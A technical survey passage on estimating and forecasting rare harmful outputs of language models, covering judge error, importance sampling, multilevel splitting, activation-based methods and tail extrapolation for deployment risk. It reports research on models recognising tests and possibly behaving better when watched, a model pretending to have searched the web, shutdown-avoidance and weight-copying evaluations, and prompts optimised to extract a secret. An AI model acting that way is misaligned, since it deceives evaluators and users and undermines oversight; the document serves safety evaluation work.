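| Rechecking every flag | 226 |

Rechecking requires about 44,000 sampled responses, of which the judge flags 226 and about four are harmful. The saving is this large because flagged and unflagged responses differ so much. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also uses a model to judge everything and people to review a sample, with a different sampling rate in each stratum. In its two-stratum example, varying the rates reduces the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%.

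The person rechecking has to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming one false flag in 100 would add about two harmless responses to the four counted correctly as harmful. Many flags are also likely to be borderline. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compares the majority vote of five judge models with the consensus of three people on 500 responses. The two agreed on 89.6% of the harm labels. Of the disagreements it analyses, most concerned borderline severity, and only 12.8% were clear mistakes by the models.

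Rechecking also can't recover harmful responses that the judge missed. If the judge's sensitivity is 45% rather than the assumed 90%, the estimate is half what it should be. Sensitivity may well be lower for some kinds of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are generally poor at identifying unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at identifying explicit harm such as violence.

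Reading a random sample of the unflagged responses gives some protection against harmful responses the judge missed, and PPI can combine this sample with the rechecked flags. The evaluator divides each difference between a human label and a judge label by that response's chance of being read, which is 1 for a flag. If a person reads 500 of the 44,000 unflagged responses, one harmful response among them would have a weight of 88 and raise the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, or 20 times the true rate. If all 500 are harmless, up to 0.6% of the unflagged responses could still be harmful. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of them are harmful would take about 30,000 labels, nearly as many as an evaluation without the judge would need. With fewer labels, the estimate covers only harm that the judge can detect.

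*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas more generally. The method uses predictions to reduce the variance, as PPI does, and chooses which items to label to minimize the remaining variance. It gave narrower confidence intervals than existing methods on tabular data and image classification, where errors are far more common than the harm considered here.

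Judge error also affects importance sampling, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation of their estimates. In the earlier example, a proposal model produced 150 harmful responses out of 500, which together gave the correct estimate of 0.0001. The other 350 are harmless and have an average weight of about 1.4, because the target model produces them more often than the proposal does. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would wrongly flag about two of them. Each false flag would add about 0.3 percentage points to the estimate, nearly 30 times the true risk. The evaluator should therefore recheck the flags with the largest weights first. Any that prove harmful are also worth reading, since the proposal may be missing most harm of that kind.

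## Splitting and activation-based estimates of very small probabilities

Multilevel splitting estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones, using a score that measures how close a sample is to the rare event. Unlike importance sampling, it doesn't need a proposal model that produces the rare behaviour often enough.

### A product of larger probabilities

Let $s(y)$ be the score, and suppose the rare event occurs when the score reaches a threshold $L_K$. For any series of lower thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$,

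$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1) \times P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \times \dots \times P(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1}).$$

An evaluator might start with 1,000 samples, called particles, and set $L_1$ at the lowest score among the 100 highest-scoring particles. The evaluator replaces the other 900 with copies of these survivors and changes each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes its score below $L_1$. The 100 highest-scoring particles in the new set determine $L_2$, and the process continues until the threshold reaches $L_K$. The estimate is the product of the shares of particles that survive at each level.

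Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, divided into six levels with a conditional probability of 0.1 each. With 1,000 particles, each estimated share has a relative variance of $0.9/(1000 \times 0.1) = 0.009$. If the particles are independent within and across levels, these variances approximately add up, and the relative error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{6 \times 0.009} \approx 0.23.$$

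Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million draws for the same precision. Splitting uses 6,000 particles, plus the work of changing the copies.

Real particles aren't independent, because copies start out identical. If the random changes hardly moved them apart, each set of 1,000 copies would carry only as much information as its 100 parents, and the relative error would be 68%. The estimate also depends on the score. If the event can happen in two ways, and one of them scores poorly until the last level, the early levels will discard most of the particles that could have reached the event that way.

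### A next token over random inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a different probability from the query risk. The query risk fixes the prompt and samples the response. Wu and Hilton sample the prompt and make the model deterministic by always taking its top token. For a target token $t$, they estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[z_t(x) > z_i(x) \text{ for all } i \neq t\big],$$

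where $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $z_i(x)$ is the logit of token $i$. For a single fixed prompt, this probability would be either 0 or 1. A small value therefore means that few inputs trigger the output, not that a given input triggers it rarely. Such inputs can become common after release, for example if attackers search for them.

The inputs are strings of 21 to 34 tokens, with most or all tokens drawn independently. The eight input distributions include hexadecimal characters, English words and Python code that ends in a colon. The three models have one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to establish reference probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

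Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 model calls per target. Plain sampling would find the most likely of these tokens in about half of all runs of that size, and the least likely in about one in 15,000.

### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. The first, Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS), works as follows:

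1. Run the model on a batch of inputs and compute the gradient of the target logit. This gives a linear estimate of how much each possible token at each position would raise that logit.
2. Average these estimates into a score $s_i(v)$ for token $v$ at position $i$, and change the token's probability from $p_i(v)$ to one proportional to $p_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T}$, where the temperature $T$ sets the strength of the shift.
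3. Draw the next batch from the new distribution, update the scores and repeat, for 256 batches of 256 inputs.
4. Weight every input that triggers the target by its original probability divided by its new one, and average over all inputs.

ITGIS treats token positions separately, so it can't favour combinations, such as inputs whose last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) gives each complete input a probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{z_t(x)/T}$. It samples from this distribution with a random walk that changes one token at a time. MHIS uses the gradient to propose replacements, and an acceptance rule ensures that the walk visits inputs with the intended frequencies in the long run.

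Both methods return zero if they never find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a 256-bit code, and nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but it is easy to estimate that code's probability by treating the output as random.

### Recombining activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't need a triggering input. It uses the network's activations just before the final step that computes the logits, which in these models form a vector of 512 numbers:

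1. Run the model on $n = 65{,}536$ random inputs and record the vectors.
2. Whiten the vectors, which means subtracting their mean and applying a linear transformation that gives every coordinate a variance of 1 and removes correlations.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes $t$ the top token, and take its direction $d$.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part $a$ along $d$ and a remainder $b$.
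5. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, and report the share of the $n^2$ combinations that make $t$ the top token.

This gives about 4.3 billion combinations, so the smallest possible estimate above zero is about 2 in 10 billion. For each remainder, the program finds the range of values along $d$ that makes $t$ the top token, then counts the recorded values in that range, so it doesn't have to check each combination separately.

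QLD assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent, but whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose two features each occur on 1% of inputs but never together. Their correlation is only −0.01, yet treating them as independent would assign a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an output that requires both, when its true probability is zero.

The method also works best when both parts contribute about equally to the output. In Wu and Hilton's example with two independent normal variables, their formulas imply that estimating a probability of 1 in 100 million takes about 10,000 samples if both variables count equally and 28,000 if one counts twice as much. If only one matters, it takes 100 million, as with plain sampling. In their experiments, the assumption that the parts are independent seems to have been the more serious problem. With far more samples, QLD improved at first but levelled off while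 still less accurate than the search methods.

### Splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply multilevel splitting to the same activation vectors. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), uses the target's logit minus the highest other logit as its score, so the event occurs when the score reaches zero.

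GA-AMLS starts with 2,000 whitened vectors from real inputs. At each level it keeps the highest-scoring 40%, refills the set with copies and proposes 900 moves for each copy. A move adds random noise and a small push towards more typical activations. The method rejects any move that takes the score below the current level. A further acceptance rule keeps the vectors consistent with a fitted model of the activations, which Parulekar and Liu call the prior. In this prior, each whitened coordinate independently follows a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution. GA-AMLS therefore estimates how often a vector from the prior makes $t$ the top token, which may differ from how often a real input does.

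An event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels, for which the independence formula gives a relative error of 13%. Repeated runs on the same token had a typical spread of at most a factor of 1.3. But the errors varied much more between tokens, with a standard deviation ranging from a factor of 5 to more than 1,000 depending on the model and inputs. Several runs can therefore agree on an estimate that is far from the truth.

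The prior seems to cause many of the worst errors. On 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, Parulekar and Liu counted how many estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The share was 92% with a normal prior, 8% (one token) with the standard Student-t prior, and zero with heavier tails. They chose the prior using more common tokens, which plain sampling can measure, but a prior that fits those tokens may still be wrong for rarer ones.

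### The cost of an estimate that is too low

To compare methods across such a wide range of probabilities, Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, and it is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula, $a\hat p^{\,c} + b$, before scoring them. With this adjustment, both search methods beat QLD on average for all three models. But the fit uses the true probabilities of other tokens, which an evaluator normally wouldn't have.

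Parulekar and Liu avoid the adjustment with their Shifted-Power Bregman loss. In its basic form, it is

$$p^{\alpha-2} \int_{p}^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$, the loss equals the Itakura–Saito loss. At $\alpha = 1.5$, it equally penalizes estimates that are too high or too low by the same factor.

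| Estimate, with $\varepsilon = 0$ | Loss at $\alpha = 1.5$ | Loss at $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |

The next table gives the average losses of QLD and GA-AMLS over the eight input distributions. Parulekar and Liu also corrected a bug in QLD, which improved its results.

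| Model | QLD, $\alpha = 1.5$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha = 2$ | GA-AMLS, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67 | 17 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 54 | 51 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47 | 28 | 857 | 4,547 |

QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS is closer on average but sometimes gives estimates that are far too low. At $\alpha = 2$, a few such underestimates outweigh many good estimates. An evaluator who mainly fears missing a risk therefore has reason to prefer QLD, which is also 300 to 400 times faster per token.

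The best number to report depends on the loss, even when the evidence is the same. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the report with the lowest expected loss is the ordinary mean of the two possibilities, 5 in a million, at $\alpha = 2$ and their geometric mean, 1 in 10 million, at $\alpha = 1.5$. An evaluator who wants to predict the number of harmful responses in deployment needs the ordinary mean.

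Both search methods did much worse than QLD on this loss, mainly because they often returned zero. The loss from a zero estimate depends on $\varepsilon$. At $\alpha = 2$ and the table's value of $\varepsilon$, that loss is about 3,000 for an event with probability one in a billion and 30 million for one with probability 1 in 100,000. One loss of 30 million among 256 tokens raises the average by more than 100,000. The search methods' large averages therefore show that they returned zeros, but are weak evidence of how accurate their other estimates were.

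The reference probabilities are also uncertain. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four hits, so the relative error is 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens with fewer than 20 hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at $\alpha = 1.5$. It kept its lead only when the loss gave extra weight to the rarest remaining tokens.

### Tilting the distribution of responses

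Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, return to a fixed prompt with randomly sampled responses. They sample from a tilted distribution, which favours responses with extreme scores:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

This distribution has the same form as the optimum of preference tuning, with $\lambda s(y)$ in place of the reward divided by $\beta$. It favours high scores when $\lambda$ is positive and low scores when $\lambda$ is negative.

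The method requires no extra training. It cuts a response at a random token and has the model write a new ending. For responses of fixed length, it always accepts the new version if $\lambda s$ has risen, and otherwise accepts it with probability $e^{\lambda(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})}$. At $\lambda = 1$, a drop of 2 in the score $s$ gives a 14% chance of acceptance. The model's own probabilities cancel in this rule, so an evaluator only needs to be able to have the model continue a partial response.

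Dorman and colleagues run this process at several values of $\lambda$ and combine the samples. If a share $f_k$ of them comes from setting $\lambda_k$, a response has the weight

$$w(y) = \left[\sum_k f_k\,\frac{e^{\lambda_k s(y)}}{Z(\lambda_k)}\right]^{-1}.$$

The constants $Z(\lambda_k)$ are unknown, so the method estimates them from the same samples by solving a set of equations.

They tested this on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, using 100-token continuations of one opening about a rhinoceros. The two scores were a readability index based on word and sentence length, and the log-probability of the text. With about 400 million generated tokens per method, the tilted samples covered scores far beyond those in 4.2 million plain samples and gave much narrower relative margins of error in the tails.

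Dorman and colleagues had no independent reference for checking their estimates at the most extreme scores. Doubling the number of steps changed some of those estimates by nearly their full size, so they claim only that the estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

The samples also show that a score can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. One of the texts that the index rated hardest to read was a story about a friend named "Trurururu", with the syllable "ru" repeated dozens of times. The index counts letters per word, so the sampler found very long nonsense words instead of difficult prose.

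### Splitting partial responses

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* applies splitting to partly written responses. Suppose the program starts 1,000 responses with a weight of 0.001 each. After a few tokens, it sorts them into groups and gives every group the same number of places. If 10 of the partial responses look likely to become harmful, the program fills 500 places with copies of them. The copies share the original total weight of 0.01, so each has a weight of 0.00002. The model then continues each copy with newly sampled tokens. If five copies become harmful responses and nothing else does, the estimate is $5 \times 0.00002 = 0.0001$.

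The estimate is unbiased no matter how the program forms the groups, but its precision depends on the grouping. The paper measured this on a TinyStories model with 33 million parameters, using the earlier toxic-story prompt, whose reference probability is 1.24 in 100,000. The gain in the table is the number of plain samples needed for the same precision, divided by the number of samples the method used.

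| How the program groups partial stories | Gain | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 | 91% |
| By the toxicity of the text so far | 0.38 | 6% |
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity | 1.0 to 2.2 | 3% to 9% |

Grouping by toxicity alone did worse than plain sampling, because an early fragment rarely shows how a story will end. Activations carried more information at that stage. The best versions almost always found at least one toxic story, while plain sampling with the same budget would have returned zero 84% of the time. But even with a gain of 2.2, the standard deviation of a single run was about 160% of the reference probability.

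For the paper's three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, described earlier, the spread of the estimates implies gains of about 0.9, 0.6 and 5.3. Each figure comes from only five runs, too few to establish an advantage over plain sampling.

### Whole harmful responses from large models

For splitting or tilting to work on harmful responses, the score must change well before a response becomes harmful. A yes-or-no judge gives every refusal the same score, so tilted sampling that started from a refusal could find its first harmful response only by chance. Dorman and colleagues make the same point about properties that are zero for most responses, and recommend a smoother substitute that correlates with the property.

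Splitting also requires the rare event to break down into several less rare steps. Suppose a model refuses unless its reply opens with "Sure", which happens one time in a million. Splitting partial responses can't help, because there is nothing to split before the first token. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can instead read off the probability of "Sure", start responses with it and measure how many become harmful. Splitting is better suited to harm that develops gradually over a long response.

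The activation methods also rely on the final activation vector fully determining the top next token, so that the event corresponds to an exact region of activation space. With a fixed prompt, the vector before the first response token is always the same, so there is no distribution to fit. Later vectors depend on the sampled tokens, and whether the finished text is harmful depends on a judge. A classifier could predict harm from the activations, but splitting would push it towards extreme vectors unlike those it was trained on, and some of those vectors might not correspond to any text.

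Better sampling doesn't correct the judge's errors either, so people would still need to recheck the flagged responses.

The methods still need testing on large tuned models at the probabilities they are meant for. Dorman and colleagues argue that compute is no barrier, since their results took roughly one billion tokens, about as many as Google processes with its Gemini models in one second. That total covers one prompt and 100-token responses, and a larger model might need more steps. Checking an estimate of one in a million to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 100 million responses to a single prompt. A first test could use less compute by using events whose probability an evaluator can establish in another way, as Yang and colleagues did for importance sampling, though success on those events wouldn't show that the score captures every kind of harm.

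## From the risk of one query to the risk of a deployment

A query risk describes one prompt, but a deployed model receives millions of different ones. If $n$ queries have query risks $p_1, \dots, p_n$, an evaluator may want to know:

- the average risk, $\bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$, which gives the expected number of harmful responses when multiplied by $n$;
- the chance of at least one harmful response, which is $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$ if the responses are independent;
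- the highest risk, $\max_i p_i$.

If each of a million queries has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful response, they produce one harmful response on average. The chance of at least one is $1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1}$, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same numbers but approximate this chance by $n\bar p$, which gives 100%. The approximation is accurate only when $n\bar p$ is well below 1.

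The table compares this case with two other invented deployments.

| A million queries | Expected harmful responses | Chance of at least one | Highest query risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 1 in a million | 1 | 63% | 0.0001% |
| Ten at 10%, the rest at zero | 1 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 at 5%, the rest at 1 in 10 million | 5.1 | 99.5% | 5% |

The first two deployments have almost the same expected count and chance of harm. But in the second, a user who finds one of the ten risky queries needs about ten attempts to get a harmful response, compared with a million in the first.

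In the third deployment, 0.01% of the queries produce 98% of the harmful responses. A random sample of 1,000 queries would include none of these risky queries 90% of the time. In that case, even with perfect estimates for all 1,000 queries, the evaluator would put the average risk at 1 in 10 million, 51 times too low.

### The same request in other words

Small changes in wording can turn a low-risk query into a high-risk one. Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 to reword each StrongREJECT request 25 times, without trying to defeat the target model's safety training. Grok-3 refused to reword four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309 requests and 7,725 rewordings. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the risk of each rewording and found that rewording a request could change its risk by several orders of magnitude.

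For the question on which Phi-4 had an estimated risk of 5 in a trillion, the riskiest rewording had a risk of 0.15%, or 300 million times as high. On the same question, Llama-3.1-8B's risk rose by a factor of 10,000. On another question, Qwen2.5-7B's risk rose from 0.02% to 45%.

These ratios may be exaggerated because the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high and the estimate of 5 in a trillion may be far too low. A separate check with plain sampling is more reliable. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to the original wording and 100 to the riskiest rewording. The table shows the percentage of requests that received at least one harmful response.

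| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Some of the increase could come from rewordings that changed the meaning of the request. Angell and colleagues describe the rewordings as generally equivalent to the originals, but one of their published examples drops an explicit mention of violence. Still, the results show that a risk estimate for one wording poorly predicts the risk when users ask for the same thing in their own words.

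### Forecasting the highest risk from observed risks

Let $F(t)$ be the share of queries whose risk is at most $t$. If a deployment draws $n$ queries independently, all of them stay at or below $t$ with probability $F(t)^n$. The chance that at least one exceeds $t$ is therefore

$$1 - F(t)^n.$$

If 1% of queries have a risk above 10%, 100 new queries have a 63% chance of including at least one such query.

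To test this forecast, Angell and colleagues randomly assigned 30% of the rewordings to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. They took $F$ directly from the estimated risks in the evaluation set, and they report that it reliably predicted the highest risks in the deployment set.

The test was easier than a real deployment would be, because the forecast had to predict risks for new wordings of familiar requests rather than for new requests. Angell and colleagues seem to have split the rewordings individually instead of keeping those of the same request together. A request with 25 rewordings then has only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of having none in the evaluation set.

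The formula also gives no information about risks higher than any in the evaluation set. That set had about 2,300 queries, and the simulated deployment had about 5,400. The forecast chance that at least one deployment query exceeds $t$ is 90% if exactly one evaluation query does, but zero if none does. By the rule of three, however, zero out of 2,300 is consistent with up to 0.13% of queries exceeding $t$. At that rate, at least one of the 5,400 would almost certainly exceed it. Forecasting beyond the highest observed risk requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

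### Extrapolating the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose such an assumption. They use the term elicitation probability for the query risk, since the behaviour need not be harmful. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each evaluation query and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
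2. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Fit the line $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$ through the ten highest scores by least squares.
3. Set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is $-(\log n + b)/a$.
4. Convert this score back to a probability, which is the forecast of the highest risk among $n$ queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the rescaled maximum of many independent draws approaches one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is nearly straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with the steady fall in a language model's loss as training increases. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it correct.

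On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $\log p$ by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has a risk above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a risk above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so an evaluator who has seen no harmful responses could still forecast a highest risk of $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries, 1.7% for 100,000 and 6.5% for a million.

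The same line gives the share of queries whose risk exceeds a chosen level. Jones and colleagues forecast the chance that a deployment produces at least one harmful response. They simulate deployments by drawing query risks from the observed distribution and its extrapolated tail.

### Forecast errors on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

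The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

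A second set of tests used multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying model weights elsewhere. The queries differed in their system prompts, which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities. The average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude. It rose to 0.19 on questions where no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. Forecasts are most useful in these cases. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it does when it can respond freely.

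### A fixed sentence in place of harmful responses

For most of the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, or of a keyword in that sentence given the words before it, rather than the probability of a harmful response. Either can be computed in a single pass through the model, but the sentence's probability excludes every other way of wording the same information. A forecast that is accurate for the sentence could therefore be poor for harmful responses in general.

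They checked this on Claude 3.5 Haiku by sampling 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained the keyword anywhere. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for forecasts that reused the highest risk in the evaluation set. This supports the method on a more realistic measure, though a response can contain a keyword without giving usable instructions.

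Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to estimate the probability of any harmful response. Angell and colleagues produced such estimates but did not extrapolate them with the Gumbel line. Pernice and Aranguri's method in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which blends a model with a less safe variant, is another possible source of estimates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests GA-AMLS, the splitting method described earlier, but this method would need adapting before it could estimate the risk of a fixed query.

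### Kinds of query missing from the evaluation

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when the Gumbel forecast fails and separates its error into three parts. Noise in the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can make it too high or too low. A rare, risky kind of query that appears in the deployment but not in the evaluation set makes it too low.

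In one constructed example, a model must keep a password secret, and 0.32% of queries are prompts optimised to extract it. A set of 44 evaluation queries contains none of these prompts 87% of the time, while a deployment of 891 queries contains at least one 94% of the time. If the scores on ordinary prompts carry little information about the optimised ones, no forecasting formula can make up for the absence of optimised prompts from the evaluation set.

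The same problem may affect real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a deployment of 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

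Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were more often too high. This difference may come from the queries. One set of instructions produced all the misuse queries for a given substance, while WildChat's prompts come from many users with different aims.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its scores lie closer to the line. On the toxic prompts, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 while changing the model very little. They warn that this training might lower the model's measured score without making it safer, for example by moving the harmful text later in the response.

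### Changes in what users ask

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but small differences between the two can matter a great deal for the highest risks. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions of risk scores can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still differ by any amount in their highest scores, if the deployment is large enough. Suppose a new jailbreak appears in one query in 100,000 and works half the time. Most comparisons of traffic before and after its appearance would miss it, but a million queries would include about ten uses and five harmful responses.

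In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how well past queries to OpenAI's models predict later behaviour. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, using the previous model's rates as the prediction was about as accurate overall.

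The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, a factor of 21. They attribute most of this to differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, the change in queries would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. Predictions were less accurate with older queries. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent traffic.

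These results are encouraging for average rates of fairly common behaviours, but they don't test forecasts of rare ones. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They also caution that their results don't cover sudden changes in what a model can do, which may lead users to make new kinds of requests.

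A model may also respond differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model produces fewer harmful responses when it detects a test, its measured query risks will be too low even when the requests match those in deployment.

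### Queries that depend on one another

Real queries aren't independent, because users copy prompts from one another and reuse those that work. Suppose a deployment's million queries consist of 1,000 different texts, each sent 1,000 times, and each text has a 1 in a million chance of always producing harm. The expected number of harmful responses is still one, but the chance of any harm is only 0.1%, and when harm occurs, there are at least 1,000 harmful responses. The expected number alone doesn't distinguish this deployment from one with occasional isolated failures.

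An attacker who adjusts each query based on the last can reach a high risk of harmful output much sooner than random sampling would. Even when the attacker only repeats one request, the risk is hard to forecast far ahead. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a smaller number of attempts per request to predict how often attacks succeed within $N$ attempts, and finds that the error grows with $N$.

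### Noise in the highest estimate

The highest estimated risk tends to be too high because it often belongs to a query whose risk was overestimated by chance. Suppose 10,000 queries all have a risk of 0.1%, and an evaluator samples 100 responses to each. In 78% of such evaluations, at least one query produces three or more harmful responses, so its estimated risk is at least 3%, or at least 30 times too high. The Gumbel line uses only the ten highest scores, so it can extrapolate this noise to larger deployments. With importance sampling, a single harmful response with a very large weight can also inflate the highest estimate.

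Comparing a forecast with a simulated deployment may not expose the inflation, because the highest deployment risk is also inflated if the evaluator estimates the risks from equally small samples. This probably mattered little in Jones and colleagues' check on Claude 3.5 Haiku when the highest risks were near 50%, where 100 responses give a standard error of five percentage points. The inflation matters more when risks are low. An evaluator can reduce it by drawing new responses to the queries with the highest estimates and re-estimating the risks from the new responses alone, as Angell and colleagues did when they checked the riskiest rewordings.
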